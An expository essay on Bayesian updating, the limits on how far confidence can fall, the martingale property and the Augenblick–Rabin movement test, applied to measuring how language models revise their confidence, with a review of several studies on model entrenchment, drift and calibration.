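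Explaining away involves two possible causes of one effect. Suppose a kitchen light fails to come on. Only a power cut or a blown bulb could be responsible, and each independently has a prior probability of 0.1. The light's failure raises the credence in a power cut from 0.10 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Finding that the bulb has blown returns it to 0.10, since a blown bulb is enough to explain the failure. In an empty context, learning that the bulb has blown does not change the credence in a power cut. The readings therefore follow the same pattern as those for the notice about the courier's software.

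Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested explaining away in more than 20 models and compared them with 48 undergraduates from an earlier experiment. They measured it as the probability of one cause when the other was absent minus its probability when the other was present, with the effect present in both cases. In the kitchen example, this difference is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The students' difference was about 0.1, and most of the models' were much larger.

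The larger difference doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the questions gave no base rates and so had no single right answer. The models' answers generally fit the assumption that the two named causes were the only ones, which would justify a large difference. The students' answers generally fit the assumption that there could be other causes, such as a tripped fuse, which would justify a smaller one. Irrelevant text also weakened explaining away in many models, which is harder to defend because the text changed nothing about the causes. Asking the models to reason step by step largely reversed this effect.

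Some earlier models were less consistent than people on these problems. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), the correlation between a model's answers and those of a fitted causal network ranged from 0.559 to 0.882, compared with about 0.77 for people.

### The limit on a single fall

Coherent credences can fall sharply, but the rules of probability limit how far one piece of news can lower them. The limit depends on how surprising the news is.

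Let c be the credence in a conclusion C before the news, and b the credence that the news B is true. After learning B, the credence that C is false is P(not-C and B) divided by b. The numerator can't be larger than P(not-C), which is 1 − c. It follows that:

P(C | B) ≥ 1 − (1 − c) / b

At worst, the news excludes none of the possibilities in which C is false, and dividing by b scales up their probability. Gilio's *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives the same bound as (c + b − 1)/b and shows that it is exact. If c and b add up to 1 or less, the credence can fall to 0.

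Rearranging the formula shows that, before a fall from c to d, a coherent reader's credence in the news could have been at most (1 − c)/(1 − d).

| Credence before | Credence after | Highest prior credence in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore requires news to which the reader had given a probability of at most 0.2. The parcel example is exactly at this limit. Software filled in 20 of the 100 log entries, so a reader who had seen the entry should have given the notice's content a probability of 0.2.

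New evidence can't lower a credence of 1, just as added premises can't make a valid proof invalid, unless the reader had given that evidence a probability of 0. In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij makes the same point about reasons, whose strength he measures by the probability of the conclusion given the premises. A reason with a strength of 1 keeps that strength when premises are added, as long as all the premises can be true together. A model that reports complete certainty and later becomes less confident either rounded its confidence up or was too confident to begin with.

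### Asking how likely the news is

The limit gives experimenters a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They put the log entry in the context and ask, in separate conversations, how likely it is that the parcel arrived and how likely it is that software wrote the entry. They then add the fact that software wrote it and ask about the parcel again. Suppose the model answers 0.9 for the parcel, 0.6 for the software, and 0.5 for the parcel once the fact is added. If the model gave that fact a probability of 0.6, learning it should lower the 0.9 to no less than 0.83, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The test doesn't show whether the model was too sure of the delivery, too ready to expect automatic entries, or too strongly affected by the news.

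The experimenter should ask a yes-or-no question about the news and promise to report the answer either way. The exact wording of any notice is very improbable in advance, so a model asked about the wording could justify almost any fall in probability. Without the promise, the decision to report the answer may itself be a clue. For example, a firm might mention its software only when customers complain about missing parcels, and the announcement would then be evidence against delivery.

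Asking one more question makes the test stricter. If the experimenter also asks how likely delivery is given that a courier wrote the entry, the four answers must obey the law of total probability:

P(arrived) = P(software) × P(arrived | software) + P(courier) × P(arrived | courier)

If the probability of software is 0.6 and the probability of arrival given software is 0.5, the first answer can be at most 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, even if arrival is certain without software.

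Potash applied this law to seven models. Each model had to infer a hidden fact from records, such as using a news source's past reports to judge whether it was careful. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call so that no answer could influence another. It then compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 0.5.

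A single violation can be an accident of wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but when Potash asked some of the questions in three different ways, most of GLM's incoherence looked like random variation, which averaging would reduce. Much more of Gemini's incoherence persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning didn't predict coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

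Incoherent answers also tended to be inaccurate. In every model, the direct answer's average error was at least 2.2 times as large on the items with big gaps as on those with small ones, partly because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The source of the error varied by model. Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than the answers implied by its parts, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's errors came mainly from the probability of the hidden fact. In a test of reversals, that probability corresponds to how likely the model thought the news was, so a model that seems to overreact to news may instead have misjudged how likely the news was.

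### Answers that depend on a threshold

Many tests record an answer instead of a probability. Suppose a reader answers "yes" when their credence is at least 0.9 and "unknown" otherwise. Their credence is 0.9 that it will rain and 0.9 that the porter will have the parcel. Out of 100 equally likely cases, 10 are dry, and the porter lacks the parcel in 10 of the rainy ones because rain sometimes delays the courier. If the reader learns that it is raining, 90 cases remain, and the porter has the parcel in 80 of them. The reader's credence that the porter will have the parcel falls from 0.90 to 0.889, so their answer changes from "yes" to "unknown".

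The reader has lost a conclusion by learning something they had already concluded, which breaks the rule of cautious monotony. They made no mistake, and their credence barely moved. How far it can fall without a mistake depends on the threshold. If the credences in the conclusion and in what the reader learns both start exactly at a threshold t, the credence in the conclusion can fall no lower than (2t − 1)/t. This limit is about 0.99 for a threshold of 0.99, but 0.75 for a threshold of 0.8 and only 0.33 for a threshold of 0.6. For a threshold of 0.9 it is about 0.89, so the threshold can't explain why a model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when it learns something it had given a probability of 0.9.

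Gilio's bounds show that other rules of system P allow a larger drop in credence from premises to conclusion. The table gives the lowest possible credence in the conclusion when both premises have a credence of 0.9. The And rule joins two conclusions into one.

| Rule | Lowest credence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cautious monotony | 0.889 |
| Or | 0.818 |
| Cut | 0.810 |
| And | 0.800 |

The losses shrink towards zero as the premises approach certainty. Ernest Adams used this fact in 1975 to justify such rules. He took "if A, normally B" to mean that the probability of B given A can be made arbitrarily close to 1. At everyday levels of confidence, cautious monotony is a sound check on a model's answers only if the experimenter also records the probabilities.

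A record of answers alone also doesn't show when evidence rightly raises a model's confidence in an answer it should still reject. Salmon discusses an example of Karl Popper's in which someone learns that a die has landed on an even number. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, but "not a six" is still the better answer. Carnap later distinguished how firm a hypothesis is from how much firmer new evidence makes it, and admitted that the first edition of his book had confused the two.

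### Weisberg's dilemma

In all these calculations, the reader learns a statement and becomes certain of it. Perception often gives no such statement. Someone who glances at a jellybean in poor light may become more confident that it is red without being able to say exactly what they learned. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this in 1965. The experience directly changes the credences in a set of exclusive alternatives E₁, E₂ and so on, and every other credence follows:

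new P(H) = sum over i of old P(H | Eᵢ) × new P(Eᵢ)

Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that Jeffrey's rule can't handle an ordinary undercutting defeater. Suppose the look of the jellybean raises a viewer's credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, and the viewer then notices that the lights are tinted red. The credence should return to 0.1. But before looking, the viewer thought tinted lights equally likely whether or not the jellybean was red. Jeffrey's rule keeps those two conditional probabilities fixed, a property called rigidity, so they are still equal after the look. Colour and lighting therefore remain independent, and learning that the lights are tinted can't lower the credence from 0.9.

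We could let background beliefs decide how far the look moves the credence, so that a viewer who already knows about the lights stays at 0.1. But then the order matters, because a viewer who sees the jellybean before learning about the lights ends at 0.9. Carl Wagner published a theorem in 2002 showing that order makes no difference only if the look multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies them by 81, so if order makes no difference, even a viewer who already knows about the lights must end at 0.9. The standard rules therefore can't both ignore order and let background beliefs undercut experience.

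The obvious repair is to update on "the jellybean looks red" instead of "the jellybean is red". This solves the problem for tinted lights. Weisberg replies that the new statement has defeaters too. For example, a neurology laboratory might call to say that the viewer is a poor judge of their own colour experiences. The same problem then arises for the statement about how the jellybean looks.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, answers that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of alternatives, one for which rigidity clearly fails. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, works out a reply of this kind, imagining that he sees a bicycle that looks green after a colleague has claimed to have slipped a colour-distorting drug into his coffee. The alternatives should be the four combinations of green or not green with drugged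 or not drugged. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.25. Seeing the bicycle might raise "green, not drugged" to 0.45 and lower "not green, not drugged" to 0.05, leaving the other two unchanged. The credence in green is now 0.70, and learning that he was drugged returns it to 0.50.

Weisberg objects that the four new numbers already contain the answer that the updating rule was supposed to supply. Miller replies that no version of conditionalization turns raw experience into credences, so the rule's inputs must always come from outside it. This reply saves the rule from inconsistency but reduces its role. Another reply, *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean*, also defends the rule's usefulness but grants that the problems of order and inputs remain.

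In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow instead changes the rule so that an experience can provide different evidence depending on which background theory is true. Sabeen sees a cube that looks red, and gives normal lighting a credence of 0.9. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If the lighting is a trick, she has no evidence about the colour, and her credence in red stays at its initial 0.5. Her credence in red therefore rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95, and falls back to 0.5 when she learns that the lighting is a trick.

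The result of Gallow's rule can still depend on the order of the evidence if Sabeen discards her evidence after each step and keeps only her current credences. The dependence disappears if she keeps her initial credences and all her evidence, and recalculates from them at each step. Philosophers haven't settled on a replacement for the standard rules. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) proposes another non-rigid rule.

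### Rereading the evidence or keeping a summary

A model with all the documents in its context can avoid most of the dilemma. It can reread both the log entry and the notice, so it can condition its starting credence on the two together and reach 0.50 whichever came first. The dilemma remains when the model doubts its own reading, for example after learning that it often misreads scanned logs. That doubt corresponds to the call from the neurology laboratory.

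The dilemma is worse for a reader who keeps only a summary, such as an AI agent whose software replaces old text with notes to save space. Suppose the notes contain only "the parcel arrived on Monday, 0.9". When the notice about the log appears, nothing in the notes connects the 0.9 to the log. The agent can keep 0.9, which is too high, or guess how much of it came from the log.

A better note, based on Miller's four combinations, would record how many log entries came from software and how many from couriers, and how many parcels in each group arrived. An agent with these figures can work out that the notice should lower its credence to 0.50. But the figures help only with a defeater that the agent foresaw, and would be useless if the firm admitted that the entry was for the house next door. Keeping the entry itself, or a link to it, would let the agent handle both cases.

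An experimenter can check for this loss by giving a model the full log in one conversation and only its own summary in another, then adding the notice to both. If the model's confidence falls only in the conversation with the full log, the model can respond to the defeater, but its summary left out the information it needed to do so.

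## How often confidence may reverse over a series of updates

A model whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 may have read rare and damaging evidence. If the same thing happens on most questions, such evidence can't be rare, and the model should have been less confident before reading it. An experimenter can test for this fault without knowing any of the correct answers, but the test needs many updates.

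### The martingale property

Someone who has seen the log entry for a Monday delivery has a credence of 0.9 that the parcel arrived. They are about to learn whether software or a courier wrote the entry. There is a 0.2 chance that they will learn software wrote it, in which case their credence will fall to 0.5. Otherwise it will rise to 1. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by probability, is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, which is their credence now.

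By the martingale property, a coherent agent expects its credence after the next piece of evidence to equal, on average, its present credence. If the agent knows that a rise is more likely than a fall, as in this case, the fall must be larger so that the two cancel on average. If the agent expected its credence to average 0.8 after seeing the evidence, it would already have a reason to lower it to 0.8.

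The property holds over any number of updates, and this limits the chance of a large fall. Suppose an agent has a credence of p and will stop looking at evidence as soon as its credence falls to q or below. Let f be the probability that this ever happens. Choosing when to stop can't change the average result, just as a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave, so the agent's final credence still averages p. If the agent stopped early, its final credence is at most q, and otherwise it is at most 1. Therefore:

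p ≤ f × q + (1 − f) × 1

Rearranging gives the limit:

f ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q)

An agent with 0.9 confidence in an answer has at most a 0.2 chance of ever falling to 0.5, and at most a 0.11 chance of ever falling to 0.1. The same limits apply to a fall in a single update, so spreading the fall over a hundred small updates does not raise them.

Rises have a similar limit. Since a credence can't go below 0, the chance of ever rising from p to r is at most p / r, which is 0.56 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of then falling back to 0.5 is at most 0.2, so a coherent agent at 0.5 has at most a one-in-nine chance of making the round trip. In the parcel example the chance is one in ten, because half the parcels have a log entry and software wrote a fifth of the entries. Each further round trip on the same question divides the limit by nine, so the chance of two is at most 1 in 81. A model that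 makes two round trips on ten questions out of 100 is almost certainly doing something wrong, provided that the experimenter chose 0.5 and 0.9 before looking at the results.

### Movement and uncertainty

Counting round trips ignores every swing that falls short of the chosen levels. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that uses every change. They measure total movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the credence, which gives 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and 0 at complete certainty. For a coherent agent, total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

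Along the path 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, movement is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Uncertainty starts and ends at 0.25, so it does not fall. The reader of the courier's log follows this path for only a tenth of parcels, so the mismatch on this path alone does not show a violation.

| What the reader learns | Share of parcels | Credence | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry; a courier handled the parcel | 50% | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
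| Entry; a courier wrote it | 40% | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Entry; software wrote it | 10% | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The parcels with a courier's entry offset the reversals, because the reader becomes certain about them with little extra movement. If the reader's confidence went from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 for every parcel, the average movement would be 0.32 and the average reduction in uncertainty would be 0.

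A little algebra shows why the averages must match. For one update from p to a new credence p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to:

(2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The agent knows the first factor before the update, and the second averages to zero by the martingale property, so their product averages to zero whatever the evidence is. The product is positive when a credence moves back towards 0.5 and negative when it moves further away. Excess movement therefore means that the agent returns towards 0.5 too readily.

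The formula can also miss a mistake. When p is 0.5, the first factor is 0, so a model that jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 after reading anything would pass the test at that step. The mistake would show up only if later evidence lowered the model's confidence again.

Reversals on a single question can sometimes be strong evidence that an agent is not updating coherently. If a coherent agent starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, its expected movement (the sum of its squared changes in confidence) is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that such an agent has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 2.69, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, or about four round trips between 0.5 and 0.9.

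There is no such cutoff for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe. An observer's credence that they will win rises slightly with each day that passes without one, and can go from 0.5 to 1 in steps so small that their squares sum to almost zero. A long, smooth rise on one question is therefore no evidence of stubbornness. Over many such elections, though, some politicians must make gaffes, so a record with no sudden drops would be suspicious.

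### Conditions for a fair test

The test is reliable only if each kind of evidence arrives as often as the agent expects. Suppose a benchmark gives a model the log entry for every parcel and then always adds the notice that software wrote it. A coherent model that thought software wrote one entry in five would drop from 0.9 to 0.5 every time, with an average excess movement of 0.32. The test would show that the model swings too much, even though it responded correctly to each notice.

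Most of the experiments on defeaters and withdrawn support plant their updates in this way, so their results can't be used directly in this test. A fair version would pick parcels at random and report entries by couriers as well as entries by software. Warning the model that the notice always follows wouldn't help, because a coherent model would then ignore the log from the start and never reach 0.9.

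Noise in the readings also causes false alarms. If each reading differs from the true credence by an independent error with variance σ², excess movement grows by 2σ² per update on average. Suppose a credence stays at 0.7 but the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each update then adds an average of 0.02 of false movement. After 16 updates the total is 0.32, the same as if the credence had moved from 0.5 to 0.9 and back.

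Augenblick and Rabin considered small measurement errors harmless. In their simulation, when 95% of readings of a 0.5 credence fell within a band 0.1 wide, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by only 2.2%. Doubling the band's width raised this to 8.4%. They also point out that large random fluctuations may be in the belief itself, in which case they are a fault to detect. Fluctuations in a model's confidence between identical calls are also a fault of this kind. Averaging several calls removes them, but a user who makes one call still gets them.

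A model can also pass by ignoring evidence. If it reads the log but disregards who wrote the entry, its confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 and stays there. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are then both 0.16, so the model passes even though it missed the defeater.

The movement test quickly detects a different fault that calibration tests miss. Suppose someone receives a series of independent clues, each right 80% of the time, and bases their credence only on the latest one. They are perfectly calibrated, yet their credence will switch between 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as the clues keep coming.

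### Hardening and swinging

An agent can violate the martingale property by becoming entrenched, so that its credence predictably moves further in the direction it already leans. It can also swing too much, so that its credence predictably falls back. Augenblick and Rabin describe four errors behind these faults with one formula:

new odds = (old odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

A coherent agent has a = b = 1. The table applies the formula to someone whose confidence is 0.9 after reading the log and who then learns that the door camera recorded no delivery. This new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/8.

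| Error | a | b | Credence after the camera | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | Equal to the fall in uncertainty |
| Neglecting earlier evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | Too much |
| Overreacting to new evidence | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | Too much |
| Clinging to the earlier view | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | Too little |
| Underreacting to new evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | Too little |

Someone who clings this strongly to their earlier view becomes slightly more confident that a delivery was made after the camera recorded none. Excess movement in confidence alone can't show whether an agent is neglecting earlier evidence or overreacting. An experimenter can tell the two apart when the correct answer is known, because neglecting earlier evidence leaves the agent less certain than it should be in the long run, while overreacting leaves it more certain.

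The test is also much better at detecting forgetfulness than stubbornness. In a simulation with 20 clues, the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty rose to 2.44 when a was set to 0.75, but dropped only to 0.90 when a was set to 1.25.

People's confidence tends to swing back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement in the forecasts exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, and reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

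### Confidence that hardens during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for entrenchment in models that reason step by step. They recorded the confidence before each step and the change during it, then fitted a straight line to predict the change from the earlier confidence. Its slope is the Martingale Score. A coherent agent scores 0 on average, and a positive score means that high confidence tends to rise and low confidence tends to fall. With a score of 0.1, confidence that starts at 0.9 gains 0.04 more per step, on average, than confidence that starts at 0.5.

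They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a research paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on paper acceptance and 0.103 on opinions.

The prompt's instructions made little difference to the average score. Across all the experiments, it was 0.072 when the prompt asked the model to question its own opinion, 0.075 with no such prompt, and 0.082 when the prompt told it to argue only for what it already believed. All three negative scores came from this last prompt, on the research papers, where one would expect the most hardening. This may be because a model that starts close to 0 or 1 has little room to harden further.

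Having two copies of a model debate each other worked better on forecasts. None of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative.

A positive score means that a model's earlier and later confidence numbers are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which are wrong. If the model's first impressions were too cautious, its confidence should move away from 0.5 as it thinks the question through. The forecasts give some reason to think the later numbers are wrong. Setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, and at a score of about 0.04 the typical forecast was worse than always answering 0.5. But this is only a correlation across setups, and weaker models could both move further from 0.5 and forecast worse.

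A more serious doubt concerns how He and colleagues measured confidence. A second model, usually GPT-4o, acted as a judge, estimating the probability an outside observer would give after each step. It was shown the whole chain of reasoning at once, although its instructions were to use only the steps up to that point. Suppose a coherent reasoner's confidence always starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 or 0.1. If knowing the ending shifts the judge's first estimate to 0.54 or 0.46, higher starting estimates will precede rises and lower ones will precede falls. The score will then be positive even though the reasoner made no error. Other judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but they could all have made the same mistake. Showing the judge one step at a time would show whether knowing the ending affected its estimates.

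### Drift when a model repeats its answer

A model's confidence can also move predictably when the only new input is its own output. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping all previous answers in the context. They read each option's probability directly from the token probabilities, so they needed no judge.

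A model gets no new information about the question from its own answers, so its average probabilities should stay where they started. Llama's drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when Kim and colleagues began by placing in the context a few answers that the model had given in separate conversations. It also shrank after they fine-tuned the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones.

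Some of this drift probably comes from how unusual the task is. On a common-sense test, Llama was right 78.0% of the time when it answered once, but only 50.0% when it answered repeatedly without extra answers to start it off. Adding five such answers restored its accuracy to 78.0%. The model may have needed a few lines to work out the task, which is a different problem from misjudging evidence.

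Stable averages don't guarantee that a model is coherent. A model could reason its way to answer A in half of its runs and to answer B in the other half, while its average credence stayed at 0.5. The martingale property permits this pattern in general, since evidence can settle a question either way. But here no evidence arrived, so a coherent agent's credence wouldn't change in any run.

Reducing drift also doesn't reliably improve calibration. On the common-sense test, starting with five earlier answers raised the repeated-answer method's calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Combining those earlier answers with fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.067, below the 0.107 for a single direct answer.

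### Agents that swing when data arrive

The opposite fault appeared when models received real data. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on finding the best combination of ingredients in problems such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results from a table of existing measurements. One version of the prompt named the real chemicals, another used generic labels, and a third disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees.

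A judge model read the tested model's reasoning from each round and estimated that model's confidence that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. Akke and colleagues applied the movement test and the Martingale Score to these estimates. In every round and with every version of the prompt, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty and the score was negative, so confidence fell back too readily. The first results changed confidence about three times as much as later ones did. Early data can be the most informative, so a large first change is not a fault in itself.

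Akke and colleagues corrected for noise before accepting these results, because it distorts both the Martingale Score and the movement test. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will usually be lower, so even a coherent agent appears to retreat from its high readings. To correct the slope, they replaced the current reading with the one from a round earlier, because an error in that older reading doesn't affect the latest change. For the movement test, they estimated the movement caused by noise from how successive changes tend to cancel, and subtracted it.

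They checked both corrections on a simulated coherent agent with noisy readings:

| Measure | Expected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | 0 | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement per update | 0 | 0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the corrections, both tests would have flagged an agent that did nothing wrong. The corrections assume that errors in successive readings are unrelated, which may not be true if the judge repeatedly misreads the same phrase. But Akke and colleagues found the same swings when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, so misread text is unlikely to explain all of them.

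Akke and colleagues' conclusion that the models overreacted to the data is less certain. A model that was too sure of an early guess would also back away from it predictably, even if it weighed each new result correctly. The readings were overconfident compared with the true results, although either the models or the judge could be responsible. Misplaced trust in chemical knowledge can't fully explain the swings, because they were just as large in the disguised version, where the models had no such knowledge to use.

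These findings seem to contradict those of He and colleagues. Noise can't explain the contradiction, because it lowers the Martingale Score, so correcting the earlier study for noise would make the entrenchment look worse. The main difference is that He and colleagues gave their models no new evidence during the reasoning, while the biochemical agents received new results in every round. A model could become more set in its view while thinking and then give too much weight to the next result. But the two studies also used different models and judges, so the contrast is only suggestive. Measuring one model's confidence before it thinks, after it thinks and after it receives new data would show whether both faults occur together.

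### Dips that depend on the order of the evidence

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tracked a model's confidence through 20 updates. They gave it points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and after each point asked it to predict the curve's height at 41 places without reasoning first. They measured confidence as the average token probability of the predicted numbers. The 300 runs covered six families of curve, such as straight lines and bell curves, and five ways of ordering the points.

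Confidence typically fell and then recovered. It reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first, and later when the least informative points came first. In some runs, Lei and Cooper inserted a false point where the earlier points left the least doubt, which made accuracy drop abruptly. The model recovered least when the false point came near the end, with little evidence left to correct it.

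Lei and Cooper attribute the dip to the model revising its beliefs, since each new point can only rule out curves. They contrast it with a standard statistical method, a Gaussian process, whose confidence rose steadily on the same points. But ruling out possibilities can make a coherent reader less certain, as happens with the notice about the software. The Gaussian process was also an unusually stable comparison. With its settings fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the points lie along the curve and not on their heights, so a surprising height couldn't lower its confidence.

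A dip that persists when averaged over many curves is harder to defend. Movement is never negative, so a coherent agent must expect its uncertainty to fall or stay the same. But the experimenters chose the mix of curves, and it may not have matched the model's prior. Lei and Cooper found that models tend to assume simple shapes such as straight lines, and only one of the six families was straight. A model that gave most of its probability to straight lines would often see curves it had given low probability, and would be right to lose confidence for a while.

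The effect of order on the final predictions is better evidence of a fault. In the runs without false points, every ordering ended with the same 20 points in the context. The Gaussian process reached the same final state each time, but the language model's final predictions could differ. That difference would be coherent only if the model treated the order as evidence about the shape of the curve, which the prompt gave no reason to do.

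## Whether confidence should rise with every new clue

By the martingale property, a coherent agent can't expect its own credence in an answer to rise. Yet people usually hope to become surer as they learn more, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this a requirement for language models in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. They want a model's confidence to match its accuracy at every turn of a conversation and to rise as useful information arrives, so every reversal counts against the model.

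### The case for steady growth

The requirement is most convincing in a guessing game. A model has to name a city and learns, one fact at a time, that the city is in Asia, that it is inland, that its climate is tropical, and that it is in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor, Indonesia. Each fact is true of Bogor and rules out other cities. By Bayes's rule, the new credence in a hypothesis H is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). If H guarantees the evidence, P(E | H) is 1 and the new credence is P(H) / P(E), which is never lower than P(H). As long as the choice of questions doesn't depend on the city, a model that becomes less confident in Bogor after learning that the city is inland has made a mistake.

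Steadily growing confidence would also help an AI agent decide whether to ask another question or act on what it knows. Agents often face this choice, and a confidence score that rises and falls as clues come in is a poor guide to it.

Zhang and colleagues measure how closely confidence matches accuracy with InfoECE, a version of expected calibration error that bins answers by how far the conversation has progressed instead of by confidence. A lower score means a closer match. Because conversations differ in length, turn i of a conversation with L turns counts as i / L of the way through.

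They measure growth with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation:

tau = (pairs in which the later confidence is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

For confidence readings of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A conversation in which confidence always rises scores 1.

They also introduced a confidence measure called P(SUFFICIENT). An older measure, P(TRUE), is the probability that the model picks "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. P(SUFFICIENT) is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the information so far is enough to show that the answer is exactly this one. A lucky early guess of Bogor should then get a low P(SUFFICIENT), because other cities still fit the clues.

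The tests used four models from 2024, on the city game, a game of twenty questions, and two sets of quiz questions whose clues become easier. These are the city-game results for the two larger models:

| Reading | Llama-3.1-70B: InfoECE | Llama-3.1-70B: tau | Qwen2.5-72B: InfoECE | Qwen2.5-72B: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
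| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| P(TRUE) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

The models named the right city on fewer than one turn in five, so most of these readings were far too high. P(SUFFICIENT) did much better here, but it wasn't the best on every task. Agreement among samples was usually the best calibrated on the quiz questions, and P(SUFFICIENT) had a slightly larger error than P(TRUE) for Qwen2.5-72B on Twenty Questions.

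The tau values in the table measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave at each turn. When Zhang and colleagues tracked confidence in the correct answer instead, most values rose. For Llama-3.1-70B, tau for agreement among samples rose from 0.03 to 0.63, but tau for stated confidence fell from 0.17 to −0.11.

A coherent player would also show this kind of difference. Suppose a player gives Singapore a credence of 0.6 and gives Bogor, Bandung, Chiang Mai and Vientiane 0.1 each. Learning that the city is inland rules out Singapore and raises the other four to 0.25 each. Credence in Bogor rises, as the argument above requires, but confidence in the best guess drops from 0.6 to 0.25. The argument that confidence should grow steadily in this game therefore applies only to the correct answer, which a user of the model would not know.

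### The useless hint

Confidence might rise just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the newest hint with a useless one, such as the fact that the city contains buildings. For Llama-3.1-70B in the city game, P(SUFFICIENT) rose from 0.14 to 0.28 after the real hint and fell to 0.03 after the useless one.

They count this fall as a strength of the reading. It shows that length alone isn't pushing the number up, but the fall is also a mistake, because information that was enough to identify a city is still enough after a remark about buildings. For Qwen2.5-72B, P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 0.65 to 0.53 after the useless hint and to 0.52 after the real one, so the control didn't distinguish the useless hint from the real one. P(TRUE) in the same model rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after the useless hint.

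The form of the evidence also mattered. When Llama-3.1-70B read a short summary of the hints for twenty questions instead of the full exchange, its accuracy barely changed, but P(SUFFICIENT) dropped from 0.35 to 0.15.

### Why the truth gains on average

Most evidence differs from the facts about Bogor because a true hypothesis rarely guarantees what one will observe, but a weaker form of the growth requirement still holds. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, show that the expected credence in the true answer after new evidence is never lower than the credence before it.

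The proof is short. Suppose H is true, and let e stand for each thing the agent might observe. The agent observes e with probability P(e | H) and then has a credence of P(H) × P(e | H) / P(e). Write r(e) for the ratio P(e | H) / P(e). Averaging over everything the agent might observe gives:

expected new credence in H = P(H) × sum over e of P(e) × r(e)²

The sum is the average of r² when each e has weight P(e). The average of r with the same weights is the sum of P(e | H), which is 1. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and the expected credence is at least P(H).

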